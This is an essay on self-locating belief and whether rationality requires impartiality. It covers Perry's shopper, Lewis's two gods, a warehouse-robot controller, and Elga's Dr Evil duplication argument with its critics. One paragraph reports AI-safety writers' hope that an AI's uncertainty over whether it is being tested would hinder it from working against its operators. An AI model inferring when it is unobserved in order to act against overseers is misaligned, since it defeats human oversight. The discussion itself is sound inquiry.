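# From one's own moment of experience to all experience: must every rational mind generalise?

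## What the step is, and what "must" could mean

Every mind thinks as a single subject at a single moment, and whatever it knows about the rest of the world reaches it there. Many philosophers have held that reasoning leads a mind from that position to a view of the world that includes every experience and favours none. Some add that an intelligence far above the human level would have to reach the same view. The claim is hard to assess because it combines changes in what a mind believes, how it distributes its confidence and what it cares about. People also mean different things when they say that a rational mind "must" make these changes.

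### Twelve moments in a waiting room

Ruth, Omar and a stray dog are in a vet's waiting room from ten to eleven in the morning. Ruth is there to pay a bill, Omar works at the desk, and the dog is lying by the door with a torn claw. Ruth has a headache that starts at 10:15 and will fade by itself at 10:45. If we divide the hour into quarters, there are twelve stretches of experience, four for each of them.

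| | 10:00–10:15 | 10:15–10:30 | 10:30–10:45 | 10:45–11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | no pain | headache (**me, now**) | headache | no pain |
| Omar | no pain | no pain | no pain | no pain |
| The dog | claw hurts | claw hurts | claw hurts | claw hurts |

Each cell is an *observer-moment*, one subject's experience during one short stretch of time. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who explains in *Observation Selection Theory* (2002) that the exact length does not matter so long as the stretches are equal and short enough for the problem at hand. A quarter of an hour will do here. Bostrom is inclined to measure the stretches by the amount of experience rather than by the clock. On that measure, a dog that lived through the hour at half Ruth's mental pace would have fewer moments than she has. We will assume that the dog keeps pace with her.

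One cell is marked "me, now", which is where Ruth puts the mark at twenty past ten. Omar would put it in his own row, and Ruth will move it one cell to the right at half past ten. The rest of the table is the same for all of them.

"Me" and "now" are *indexicals*, words or thoughts whose reference depends on who says or thinks them, where and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives the example of John and Mary both saying "I am hungry". John says that John is hungry, and Mary says that Mary is. A belief that needs an indexical to express it, such as Ruth's belief that it is now twenty past ten, is a *self-locating belief*. It concerns who, where or when one is, rather than what the world is like.

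The philosopher John Perry gave the standard demonstration that such beliefs guide action in a way no others can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) builds its account around it. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, before realising that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and saw to the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "*I* am making a mess".

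Philosophers call a complete way things could be a possible world. A *centred world* is a possible world with one individual and one time marked as "me, now". Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, likens it to a map with an arrow reading "you are here". Ruth's table without the mark is a possible world in miniature, and there are twelve ways of centring it. But Liao points out that a person and a time are not enough to fix the position of a time traveller, who could be in the room twice at that time.

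Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives the reason for marking a moment and not just Ruth. His example is an insomniac who lies awake all night wondering what time it is. The man knows which night it is and where he is, but at 3:49 he doesn't know that it is 3:49. Lewis therefore attributes the ignorance to a momentary slice of the man, since the man as a whole is not mistaken about when and where his life takes place.

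### Belief, credence and value

The *factual step* is to accept that one's own observer-moment is one among many equally real ones. Ruth takes it when she grants that eleven other cells are as real as hers. A solipsist, who holds that only his own mind exists, refuses it. Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, describes the step as generalising the idea of a perspective until one can think of oneself as "one point of view among others", much as one can think of space without treating any point in it as special.

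This does not require Ruth to know what the torn claw feels like to a dog. Nagel thinks that nobody will ever know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach, but that we can still think of it as having a point of view. Ruth also does not have to rub out her mark. In Lewis's comparison, a map that leaves off the railways distorts the countryside, while a map without its "location of this map" dot distorts nothing, though there is something one cannot find out from it.

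The *view from nowhere* is Nagel's name for a description of the world that marks no position as one's own. In his 1979 lectures he wrote of a conception of "the world from nowhere within it", and the shorter phrase became the title of his 1986 book. Nagel found it puzzling that such a description could be complete and still omit which of the people in it was he. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books was less impressed, replying that it would also omit which place is here and which moment is now, and that few people stay amazed for long that "now" happens to be ten past four. They disagree about whether the omission is puzzling, but neither doubts that there are other people and other moments.

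To take the *probability step* is to set one's credences, or degrees of confidence, as if one's observer-moment were drawn from some wider class of them. In Bostrom's version, one reasons as if the present moment were a random sample. Suppose Ruth has the table, but the clock has stopped and she has lost track of time. If she treats her moment as a random draw from the twelve, each cell starts with a chance of 1/12. She knows that she is Ruth, which leaves four cells, and that she has a headache, which leaves two, so she should be 50 per cent confident that it is between 10:15 and 10:30. Drawing from her own four moments would have given the same answer. Bostrom notes that the choice of class begins to matter when the number of observers is itself in doubt.

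Suppose Ruth shrugs and says 90 per cent. She may be guessing badly, but she has not denied the reality of any cell, because knowing what exists does not determine how to divide one's confidence over it. One can also decline in more principled ways. Bostrom asks what argument would rule out different observer-moments reasoning from different classes, and in one worked example he puts an observer-moment in a class of its own.

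It is easy to slide from the factual step into the probability step without noticing. A sentence in *The View from Nowhere*, quoted in *Going Nowhere* (1990), a critical discussion of the book, refers to regarding what we find here as "a sample of the whole". Ruth's moment is certainly part of the whole, but the probability step adds that she should treat it as a *random* sample.

The *value step* is to give equal experiences equal weight in deciding what to do, whoever has them. Suppose Ruth has a headache and the dog has a torn claw, and a quarter of an hour of one is exactly as bad as a quarter of an hour of the other. Ruth has time for only one errand, and Omar cannot leave the desk to help. She can get an aspirin, which will spare her a quarter of an hour of pain, or fetch the vet, which will spare the dog half an hour. Someone who has taken the value step would fetch the vet, because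 that prevents twice as much pain.

Ruth can go for the aspirin without holding any false belief. She can recite the whole table, agree that the dog's pain is as real as hers and as bad for the dog as hers is for her, and still want to be rid of her own headache. Her want is about her own position in the world, and she could have it even if she knew everything about what the world contains. Lewis argues that ordinary wants are very often of this kind. Writing in the middle of graduate admissions season, he looks forward to the evening when he will sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over!" He already knows the date on which the chore ends, but he wants to be located after it.

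So a mind can take the factual step and refuse the other two. It can also take either of those two without the other. A gambler might treat himself as a random draw from all gamblers and care only about his own winnings. A nurse who knows exactly who and when she is has no need to treat herself as a random draw, but she might still weigh every patient's pain equally with her own.

### Reasons that point back, and reasons that do not

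Ruth's reason for buying the aspirin is that it would spare *her* some pain. Nagel, borrowing the term from the philosopher Derek Parfit, calls this an *agent-relative reason* because its general form has to refer back to the person who has it. An *agent-neutral reason* needs no such reference and holds for everyone. "It would reduce the amount of pain in the room" is an agent-neutral reason, if it is a reason at all.

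The difference shows best when the principles behind the reasons are written out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* does this with a telephone call that would cheer up a friend. Let *p* be any person and *A* any act:

- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Only the lower principle has the letter *p* in its "if" clause, which makes it agent-relative. It gives the caller no reason to call a stranger who would be just as pleased to hear from them. The upper principle does give such a reason, because the friendship is incidental to it. By the same test, egoism is agent-relative, since it holds that each person should promote their own welfare, and the kind of utilitarianism that counts everyone's welfare equally is agent-neutral.

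Agent-relative reasons are general, and anyone can understand them from outside, though they are easily mistaken for private ones. Omar sees why Ruth wants the aspirin and would say the same of anyone else with a headache, but this doesn't give him a reason to fetch it for her. In Nagel's example, if something is in Jones's interest and against Smith's, Jones has reason to want it to happen and Smith has the same reason to want it not to. Nagel counts both agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons as objective. A person who acts only on agent-relative reasons can therefore have a fully objective view of the world in Nagel's sense, which matters for any argument from objectivity to impartiality.

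Nagel also argues that pain provides agent-neutral reasons, so that anybody has a reason to want any pain to stop. Even if he is right, the value step requires more. Ruth might agree that the dog's pain gives her a reason to fetch the vet and still count her own headache three times as much. Nagel says only that the value of pleasure and pain is agent-neutral "at least in part", and he treats how far people may put their own interests first as a further question.

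### Four meanings of "must"

Suppose that somebody tells Ruth she must take one of these steps, and she declines. What has gone wrong with her?

She might have contradicted herself. This is the strongest charge, because it would apply to any mind, whatever its aims. Proving it requires identifying beliefs or principles of hers that cannot all be true. Few writers on value make this charge. Nagel considers David Hume's example of a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. He allows that the man need not be contradicting himself or have any false expectations, but still calls him unreasonable. That judgment needs a different kind of support, and Nagel bases it on what we find credible when we consider the alternatives.

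Or she might be ignoring evidence. Perry's sugar trail grew thicker with every lap of the counter, which was evidence about who was making it. Evidence about one's position can also bear on what the world is like, and Bostrom's theory is largely an attempt to explain how. Philosophers have not fully settled what such evidence obliges a mind to believe. Conditionalization, the usual rule for revising credences, never lets a certainty lapse, so a man who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon could never accept that noon has arrived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on self-locating beliefs, philosophers generally agree that the rule needs amending, but they have proposed several rival amendments.

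Refusal might also make a mind less capable, so that it fails at things it is trying to do. Perry describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it begins at noon, but sits motionless in his office at noon until he comes to believe that it begins *now*. He fails to act because nothing in his beliefs marks noon as the present, and a professor who had only the view from nowhere would miss the meeting. An argument for generalising in this sense of "must" needs instead a task that a mind fails because it refuses to generalise. Such tasks are not hard to imagine for the factual step. If Ruth took the dog for an unfeeling object, she might handle its claw carelessly and get bitten. But this incapacity counts against a mind only if there is something the mind wants to get done.

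The last possibility is that Ruth would abandon her refusal if she reflected on it. Nagel thinks we should be able to look at our lives from outside "without extreme dissociation or distaste", and a person who tried this and recoiled would have a reason to change that came from neither logic nor new evidence. A mind that can alter itself could put this test into practice. Suppose Ruth were offered a pill that would make her weigh all twelve cells equally from then on. If she would take it after thinking it through as carefully as she can, her present partiality is unstable by her own standards. If she would refuse it, her partiality has passed the test, at least for her, though a mind that started with other aims might choose differently.

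An argument that reason requires one of the steps may succeed in one of these senses and fail in the others. For each case below, we need to establish which step it supports and in what sense a mind that refused that step would be making a mistake.

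## Two gods who know every fact but not which god they are

Lewis describes two gods who know every fact about their world, though neither knows which god he is. Each has taken the factual step as far as it can go, since he knows every fact about every mind and no mind is less real to him than his own. Lewis uses the gods to argue that a complete description of the world leaves out one's own position in it. If he is right, we also need to know how much a mind can do without knowing its position.

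### What the shopper learned

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, asks what the shopper with the torn sack came to believe when he stopped following the trail of sugar. The belief that John Perry was making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had believed that he was Charles de Gaulle, he would have stopped just as readily on coming to believe that de Gaulle was making a mess.

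A description does no better than a name. Suppose the shopper thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. He would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. He could even be wrong about that, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket, and still be right that he was making a mess. Seeing himself is not enough either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle, in which the shopper sees a man with a torn sack and says, truly, "He is making a mess." The shopper doesn't realise that he is that man, so he pushes his cart faster to catch up with him.

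Perry also imagines a man lost in the wilderness that his own hiking guide describes. He would give the same answers to a true-or-false exam on the area before and after working out where he is, unless the exam included a sentence such as "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me."

In another of Perry's examples, which Lewis takes up, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but still can't tell that he is Lingens or that he is in aisle five on the sixth floor. Lewis explains that the books might eventually help him, if he learned from them that exactly one person in the world is seeing what he now sees, and that this person is Lingens, in aisle five. But he could use that information only because he already believed, without learning it from a book, that *he* was seeing these things.

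Lewis then gives Lingens a decision to make. He has read in the books about two lost amnesiacs. One is on the sixth floor at Stanford and must go down to get out, while the other is low in the stacks of the Widener library and must go up. Lingens knows that he is one of them. Each row below is one way the world could turn out.

| What the two men do | If Lingens is the Stanford man | If Lingens is the Widener man |
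|---|---|---|
| Both go down | he gets out | he stays lost |
| Both go up | he stays lost | he gets out |
| Stanford man down, Widener man up | he gets out | he gets out |
| Stanford man up, Widener man down | he stays lost | he stays lost |

If both men go down, one gets out and the other does not. Telling Lingens that this will happen would not tell him whether he will escape. Lewis remarks that the good outcome and the bad one are about 3,000 miles apart in a single world.

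### The two mountains

Better books might be all Lingens needs, but Lewis's two gods already know exactly which possible world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. For Lewis, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and to know a proposition is to know that one's own world belongs to that set. The gods therefore know every true proposition. Yet neither knows which mountain he lives on or whether he throws manna or thunderbolts. Lewis suggests that they may have an equally perfect view of every part of their world, and so cannot tell where they are viewing it from.

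If one of them found out which god he was, he would know more than before, but he would not have learned a new proposition, because he already knew them all. Lewis concludes that the god would gain the ability to ascribe a property to himself, that of living on the tallest mountain. The two gods share a world but only one of them has this property, so ascribing it to oneself cannot be the same as knowing which world is actual.

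Lewis extends this to all belief. On his account, someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where it does. So an ordinary factual belief also locates the believer, but among possible worlds rather than among the inhabitants of one world. In terms of centred worlds, each god has narrowed the possible worlds down to one but doesn't know which of two places in it to mark "me, now".

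He has another argument for the same conclusion. A madman named Heimson believes that he is David Hume, and his head may match Hume's in every way that bears on what he believes. Hume believed that he was Hume and was right, while Heimson is wrong. If they both believed one proposition about the world they share, they would both be right or both be wrong. But if each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, because only Hume has that property. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* ("de se" is Latin for "about oneself"), points out that this argument assumes that what people believe depends only on the state of their heads. Many philosophers reject that assumption, but the argument from the two gods does not depend on it.

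One could object that the gods were never omniscient. Another possible world is exactly like theirs except that the two gods have traded places, and perhaps a god who does not know which mountain he is on does not really know which of these two worlds is his. Lewis replies that even if the god knows he is in the original world, he might, for all he knows, be living on either of its two mountains. The god on the tallest mountain even knows the proposition that he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain". But he doesn't know that his sentence would express that proposition, rather than the false one it would express if the other god said it.

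The philosopher Robert Stalnaker also models belief with possible worlds, but he denies that such gods are possible. In his view, ignorance about where you are in the world is always ignorance about which world is actual. Wolfgang Schwarz explains this in the blog post *Stalnaker on self-location II*. Suppose a god wonders where he is. The other god may be thinking an exactly similar thought, but the two thoughts are distinct, just as two identical coins are. In some possible worlds *this* thought occurs on the tallest mountain, and in others on the coldest. A god who knew which world was actual would know where this thought was, and so where he was.

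Schwarz finds this hard to accept. Suppose two people start with no information and end up knowing everything, including who they are. On Stalnaker's account, neither was ever in doubt about which person she would be if the world turned out that way, even before she had any evidence. Schwarz also raises a problem about action. Two people want to meet, and both know that to do so, one must turn left and the other right. They have the same impersonal beliefs and desires, but they turn different ways.

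A god with a complete list of the thoughts in his world, and the location of each, still has to pick out which of them is "this" thought, the one he is having. Stalnaker could answer that the god is already connected to the thought because he is having it, and Stalnaker's theory does include a link between a believer and the worlds that fit the believer's beliefs. But the god has that link because of where he is, and he couldn't get it by reading the list. Stalnaker writes that "you cannot infer from an objective description" where you are, though Schwarz doubts that Stalnaker's theory entitles him to say so. The dispute is about whether the gods' ignorance is possible and how to classify it. Neither side shows how a reader could learn from an impersonal description alone which person he is.

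### Acting without "I"

Perhaps a mind could manage without the missing knowledge. Magidor, a philosopher at Oxford, calls it a myth that self-locating attitudes require a special theory. Ninan sets out how such sceptics deal with Perry's shopper. They imagine someone looking for Clark Kent, to tell him he is making a mess, who keeps walking past Superman. She tells Superman to clean up only when she realises that he is Clark Kent. Her crucial belief contains no "I", yet the case looks just like Perry's. The sceptics conclude that the shopper illustrates the general point that one can know a thing in two ways without realising it is the same thing.

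They say this about the two gods as well, but the comparison is weaker there. A being who knew every fact that names can state would know that Clark Kent is Superman. The gods know all such facts and still don't know which god they are. Ninan, who thinks that first-person attitudes do pose a problem of their own, observes that it is harder to construct a version of the gods' case without an "I".

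The sceptics have a better argument about action. *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever, 2017) gives the example of a gunman about to shoot a man named François. François believes that François is in danger, wants him to be safe, and believes that he will be safe if he ducks under the table. Cappelen and Dever regard this as a full explanation of why François ducks, although he need not have thought "I am François".

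The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* gives the natural objection that Anais has the same beliefs and desire as François, but she runs for help. Cappelen and Dever answer with their Action Inventory Model. Each agent has an inventory of actions they can perform, and an intention leads to action only if it matches one of them. François can perform François's ducking and Anais cannot, so the same intention leads to action in him but not in her.

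They need only one possible case to refute the claim that action *requires* a first-person belief, so they do not claim that people really work like this. They give several cases. A helpful god might notice François's third-person beliefs and desires and push him under the table. A chief executive too distracted to know where he is might have assistants who monitor his brain and bring him whatever he wants. A god with direct control over reality could put a beer on the table simply by intending that one be there. If Lewis's gods have powers like that, either could make manna fall without knowing whose mountain it would fall from.

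Magidor gives a more ordinary example, which Morgan (2023) describes in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*. Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she reaches into her pocket for a banknote. To do this, she doesn't need an intention about herself, just as she doesn't need one about her shoulder blade, which also has to move. Morgan accepts the example. Ofra's intention can only lead to actions by Ofra, so she doesn't have to pick herself out as the one to act. He tests this on a man who gains control of another person's unconscious body and uses it to shoot the President. The man with the intention is still the one who acts, even if he could not have lifted the weapon with his own arms.

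But Morgan thinks that nobody can act without a thought about *now*. People often carry out intentions days after forming them, so the time at which someone has an intention does not settle when they will act on it. A man who intends to do his physiotherapy exercises at 12:03 will not start them if he does not realise that 12:03 has come, just as Perry's professor stays in his office at noon. On Morgan's view, an all-knowing mind could still act if its mark lost the "me", but not if it lost the "now".

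In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry denies that he ever held the view the sceptics attack and explains that he was concerned with what indexicals convey. Jane tells Fred that a committee meeting starts at noon. Then she looks at her watch, says that it starts now, and dashes off. Both remarks give the same time, but Fred learns why she is leaving only from the one with "now". Perry does not think that Jane needs a mental word for "now" or "I" to leave. A man who sees a mug of beer learns that there is a beer in front of him, and he can reach for it without any inner word for himself. He can do this because his eyes give him information about his own surroundings and his arm moves things within his own reach.

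That concedes a good deal to the sceptics, but it doesn't explain the shopper who sees himself in the mirror with working eyes and still sets off after himself. In 1979 Perry argued that the difference lies in the shopper's state of mind. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state and will look in their own cart, even though each has a belief about a different person. The shopper at the mirror is not yet in that state, so he doesn't look in his.

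### A controller with no word for itself

A simple example shows how much of this disagreement is real. Suppose a warehouse has two identical robots, numbered 7 and 8, and one central controller. An overhead camera gives the controller the position of everything in the building, in coordinates that aren't centred on either robot. When robot 7 is about to hit a shelf, the controller sends it a stop command by wire. The controller needs only the description "the robot at position x" to do this, so its program doesn't need an "I".

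If each robot instead runs its own copy of the program, both copies receive the same camera data and calculate that the robot at position x should stop. If each copy simply sends the command to its own motors, both robots stop, and robot 8 does so unnecessarily. To prevent this, something must differ between the robots. An engineer could store the number 7 in one copy and 8 in the other, and have each copy pass on only the commands that carry its stored number. Or she could keep the programs identical and fit each robot's motors with a filter that blocks commands addressed to the other robot. The filter is an action inventory implemented in hardware, and the robots will behave the same way with either design.

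The stored number is a name, like "François". It functions as "I" only because the program uses it to decide which commands to carry out. In the other design, the filter has that role instead of any part of the program. The sceptics are therefore right that a machine can steer its own body on third-person data without representing which body is its own. But their opponents are also right that the data are not enough, because the output has to reach one body and not the other. Calling the wiring a hidden indexical would be a stretch, because a wire doesn't refer to anything and can't be mistaken about where it leads.

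But suppose that a technician swaps the connections, so that each copy of the program now drives the other robot. A complete description of the warehouse would include the fact that copy A drives robot 8 and copy B drives robot 7. To correct its commands, a copy would have to look up its own entry, and two identical copies reading the same description could not tell which entry that was. A copy could turn a wheel and watch the camera data to see which robot moved, but if both copies tried this at the same moment, both robots would move. A mind can act without knowing which of the minds in the description it is as long as its wiring is right, but it needs to know this once it has to check the wiring for itself.

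Some writers on AI safety have suggested that an AI, like the two gods, could know a great deal about the world without knowing its own place in it. It might know in detail how companies test AI systems and still be unable to tell whether it was being used or tested at that moment. Some of them hope that this ignorance would make it harder for a system to work against its operators. Others reply that a system could infer a good deal about where its answer will be used from even a routine request, such as one for help with a publicity campaign.

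### Whose experience is present

Many people feel that this leaves something out, and that it is a fact about the world that *these* experiences are the ones present. Conitzer (2018), in *A Puzzle about Further Facts*, examines the reasoning behind that feeling. By a further fact he means one that the physical structure of the universe leaves open. In his example, Fonda enters a computer lab where a program is simulating a world of humanlike agents, and a monitor shows that world from the perspective of one of them, Alpha. She infers that there must be code beyond what specifies the simulated physics and starting conditions, because something has to determine whose perspective the monitor shows. Whose perspective it shows is a further fact relative to the simulated world, and Conitzer thinks her reasoning is sound.

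Next, Fonda puts on a virtual-reality headset that shows her Alpha's perspective. She becomes so absorbed that she forgets the lab, her identity and even what colour grass is. She wonders why this perspective appears and not some other agent's, and again concludes that there must be a further fact. In the last version there is no simulation, and she asks the same question while walking around outside.

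Conitzer allows that Fonda's reasoning may be sound throughout. If it does fail, he thinks it most plausibly fails while she is wearing the headset. She has forgotten the lab, so for all she knows she is Alpha, and only Alpha's perspective could appear to Alpha. Remembering just that she was in a simulation would be enough to make her reasoning sound again. Conitzer is not entirely happy with this answer, because Fonda's conclusion in the headset is true even if, as his answer implies, she has no good reason to believe it. A change in the code would have shown her someone else's perspective.

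Her conclusion is true, however, because the world she describes is only part of the world she is in. A description that also covered the lab would include the headset, the person wearing it and the code that sends Alpha's perspective to it. If Fonda read that description with her memory still gone, she would know that Fonda was watching Alpha, but she could still ask whether she was Fonda. The two gods face the same question, and on Lewis's account the answer adds nothing to the facts about the world. Someone who believes that one perspective is present in a way that no other is has to show that even the larger description leaves out some fact about the world, and the headset example does not show that.

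### What the god gains by finding out

Suppose that one of the gods discovers that he lives on the tallest mountain. None of his earlier knowledge turns out to be false, and the other god is as real to him as before. Lewis says that the two kinds of knowledge, of what the world is like and of who one is in it, "fit together as nicely as you please". Knowing every fact had left open the question of who he was, so it had not replaced his own point of view, and the answer adds to what he knew. Even what Nagel later called the objective self, which views the world from no particular position within it, would in this god's case still have to find out which mountain he lives on.

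A mind can therefore take the factual step completely and, like Ruth, keep its mark. If it doesn't know its position, it loses only ability, and only where no helpful god or well-connected wire makes up for the ignorance.

Lewis also uses the gods to support his point that many wants concern one's own position. The gods find their world very good and want it to be exactly as it is, but neither much cares which god he is. If one of them came to want the life on the tallest mountain for himself, he would want something more without wanting the world to be any different. Lewis compares a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to be somewhere nice, whether among possible worlds or among neighbourhoods. Lewis hopes the comparison improves our opinion of the snob more than it lowers our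 opinion of the crusader.

A god who knows every fact about the world is therefore still as free as Ruth to favour himself or not. If he does not know which god he is, he also has no obvious way to decide how likely he is to be on each mountain, since he has no more facts about the world to learn.

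## A man who learns that he has an exact duplicate

One obvious answer for Lewis's god is one half, since there are two mountains and nothing in his experience favours either. Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) that a rational mind must give this answer whenever it knows that someone else in its world is having experiences exactly like its own.

His example is Dr Evil, who sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has just made a duplicate of Dr Evil. The duplicate, Dup, is in a replica of the battlestation, and his experiences match Dr Evil's at every moment, so both men are now reading the message. If, within the next ten minutes, Dup does what Dr Evil would do to surrender, the Force will treat Dup well. Otherwise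 it will torture him.

Dr Evil doesn't care what happens to Dup, but he does care whether he *is* Dup. Suppose that he would lose 10 by surrendering, whichever of the two he is, and 100 by being tortured. If his credence that he is Dup is *p*, refusing has an expected loss of 100*p*. At *p* = 1/2 the expected loss is 50, so he should surrender. He should refuse if *p* is below 1/10. If he stays certain that he is the original, he expects to lose nothing by refusing.

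### Equal credence within one world

Elga's principle of Indifference is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. He calls two centred worlds similar if they share the same possible world, differing at most in which individual and time are marked "me, now", and if the marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states at the marked times. Those individuals have the same apparent memories, and their experiences feel the same.

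The restriction to one world matters because you could have exactly your present experiences in a world containing only a deluded brain in a vat, and Elga thinks it would be absurd to consider that as likely as your ordinary view of things. Indifference does apply if the vats are in your own world. In a story Elga borrows from the philosopher Hartry Field, a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats" is feeding all of them their experiences. If he is confident that many of the brains are in exactly his state, Indifference implies that he is probably one of them. Indifference doesn't cover observers whose experiences differ from one's own, though other philosophers extend it to them.

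The condition about indistinguishable states needs a small correction. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) imagines a thousand duplicates in cells whose colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. No occupant could tell her cell from the next one. If neighbouring cells must get equal credence, then all the cells must, and a woman looking at green walls would have to take seriously the possibility that she is in the red cell. Weatherson suggests that two positions should count as similar only if they are indistinguishable from all the same positions.

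Elga argues that Dr Evil's memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind don't help him tell whether he is Dr Evil or Dup, because Dup has the same memories. Elga compares this to the case of O'Leary, who is spending the night in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes, remembering no earlier awakening gives him no reason to think that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

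### The coin and the coma

This gives Dr Evil a reason to be unsure, but not a reason to settle on one half. To get the number, Elga turns to a man called Al and a biased coin. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. In the morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Al knew the whole plan in advance. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think on waking:

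1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent.
2. It should still be 10 per cent on the supposition that he is Al.
3. It should also be 10 per cent on the supposition that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

By claim 2, "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". By claim 3, "tails, and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90 per cent, each gets 45 per cent. "Heads, and I am Al" gets a ninth of that, which is 5 per cent, and "heads, and I am the duplicate" gets the remaining 5 per cent. Al should therefore be exactly 50 per cent confident that he is Al.

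The argument depends mainly on claim 3, which Elga defends by changing the experiment so that the researchers let only one man wake. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes can work out that the supposition in claim 3 is true, so the credence he should then give heads determines whether the claim is correct. Elga says he should still give heads 10 per cent. That was Al's credence the night before, and waking gives him no new evidence about the coin, because somebody was going to wake in this state however it landed. If Al trusted his memories instead, he would wake up and say "I made it!" He could also predict the night before that whoever woke would say this, although there was a 90 per cent chance that it would be the duplicate.

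Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this reasoning is circular. They argue that Al has both lost and gained relevant information. He used to be sure that he was Al, and now he isn't. He has also learned that the answer to "who am I?" goes with the answer to "how did the coin land?" What waking tells him about the coin therefore depends on how likely he already thinks it is that he is Al. Let *a* be that credence, as it would be if both men woke, and let *h* be the chance of heads. By Bayes' theorem, a man who wakes in the coma experiment should multiply his credence in heads by

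*F* = *a* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)).

*F* equals 1, which leaves Al's credence in heads unchanged, only if *a* is 1/2. The table applies the formula to three versions of Al.

| Credence that he is Al | Heads, Al | Heads, duplicate | Tails, Al | Tails, duplicate | Heads, on waking in the coma experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 81% | 9% | 50% |
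| 100% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 100% |

Every row satisfies claims 1 and 2 without contradiction. The man in the bottom row is the one who says "I made it!"

Elga replied to them by email that he could avoid the circularity by treating claim 3 as a premise that is appealing in itself. Azhar and colleagues accept that this would work, but they don't find the premise appealing in itself. They agree with Elga that equal credence is reasonable, and even that Dr Evil should surrender, but they deny that anything compels him to think he is as likely to be Dup as Dr Evil. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, also rejects the derivation. He compares it to the mistake people make in the Monty Hall game-show puzzle when they stay with the door they first chose.

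Bradley defends Elga in *Confirmation in a Branching World* (2011). Al knows the chance of heads, which gives him reason to match his credence to it unless something defeats that reason. But for a man who is confident that he is Al, being awake defeats it. If there had been no duplicate, and tails had meant only a coma, Al could have inferred from waking that the coin landed heads. The dispute is over whether the duplicate's existence cancels that evidence entirely. Bradley also notes that Elga seems to have rejected the premise he needs here in an earlier paper, where he held that an agent's location can become relevant to a question without the agent learning anything new.

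### Weatherson's objections

Weatherson thinks Indifference treats uncertainty as if it were risk. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability. Nobody has a comparable reason to give a definite probability to any particular price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson, following the economist John Maynard Keynes, would represent this uncertainty by a range of probabilities. Al could treat his two possible identities alike by giving each a range from 0.2 to 0.8, without giving either a credence of exactly 1/2.

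On this view, uncertainty about who Al is makes him vaguer about the coin in the coma experiment. Weatherson compares this to a case in which a gambler, Mack, rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses. Before the race, she gives the die a 1/6 chance of having landed on 2. Then she hears that Mack has won, so the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 came first, and she has no idea how likely that is. Bradley finds it odd that learning something would make her vaguer about the die. He adds that Al knows as much about the coin after waking as he did before.

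In *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), Builes asks why the range should have one pair of endpoints rather than another. The least arbitrary choice is the whole range from 0 to 1, but he thinks that goes too far, because Al could then be no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is Al. The choice of range also affects whether Dr Evil should surrender. If the range is 0.2 to 0.8, his expected loss from refusing is between 20 and 80, so he should surrender whichever probability in the range he uses. If it is 0 to 1, the loss could be anything from 0 to 100, which doesn't settle what he should do. A critic of Indifference need not think that Dr Evil can be certain he is the original, since neither range allows it.

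Infinity causes a different problem. In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and given each a serial number that she can't see. If Morgan gives every number the same credence, that credence must be zero, because any positive credence repeated infinitely many times would add up to more than 1. Yet she is certain that she has some number, so her credences violate countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of several exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities, even if there are infinitely many of them. The problem is worse if Dr Evil also makes the Morgans immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years and records the number of wipes on each of them. Given any particular serial number, Morgan should be certain that her number of wipes is higher, yet given any particular number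 of wipes, she should be certain that her serial number is at least as high.

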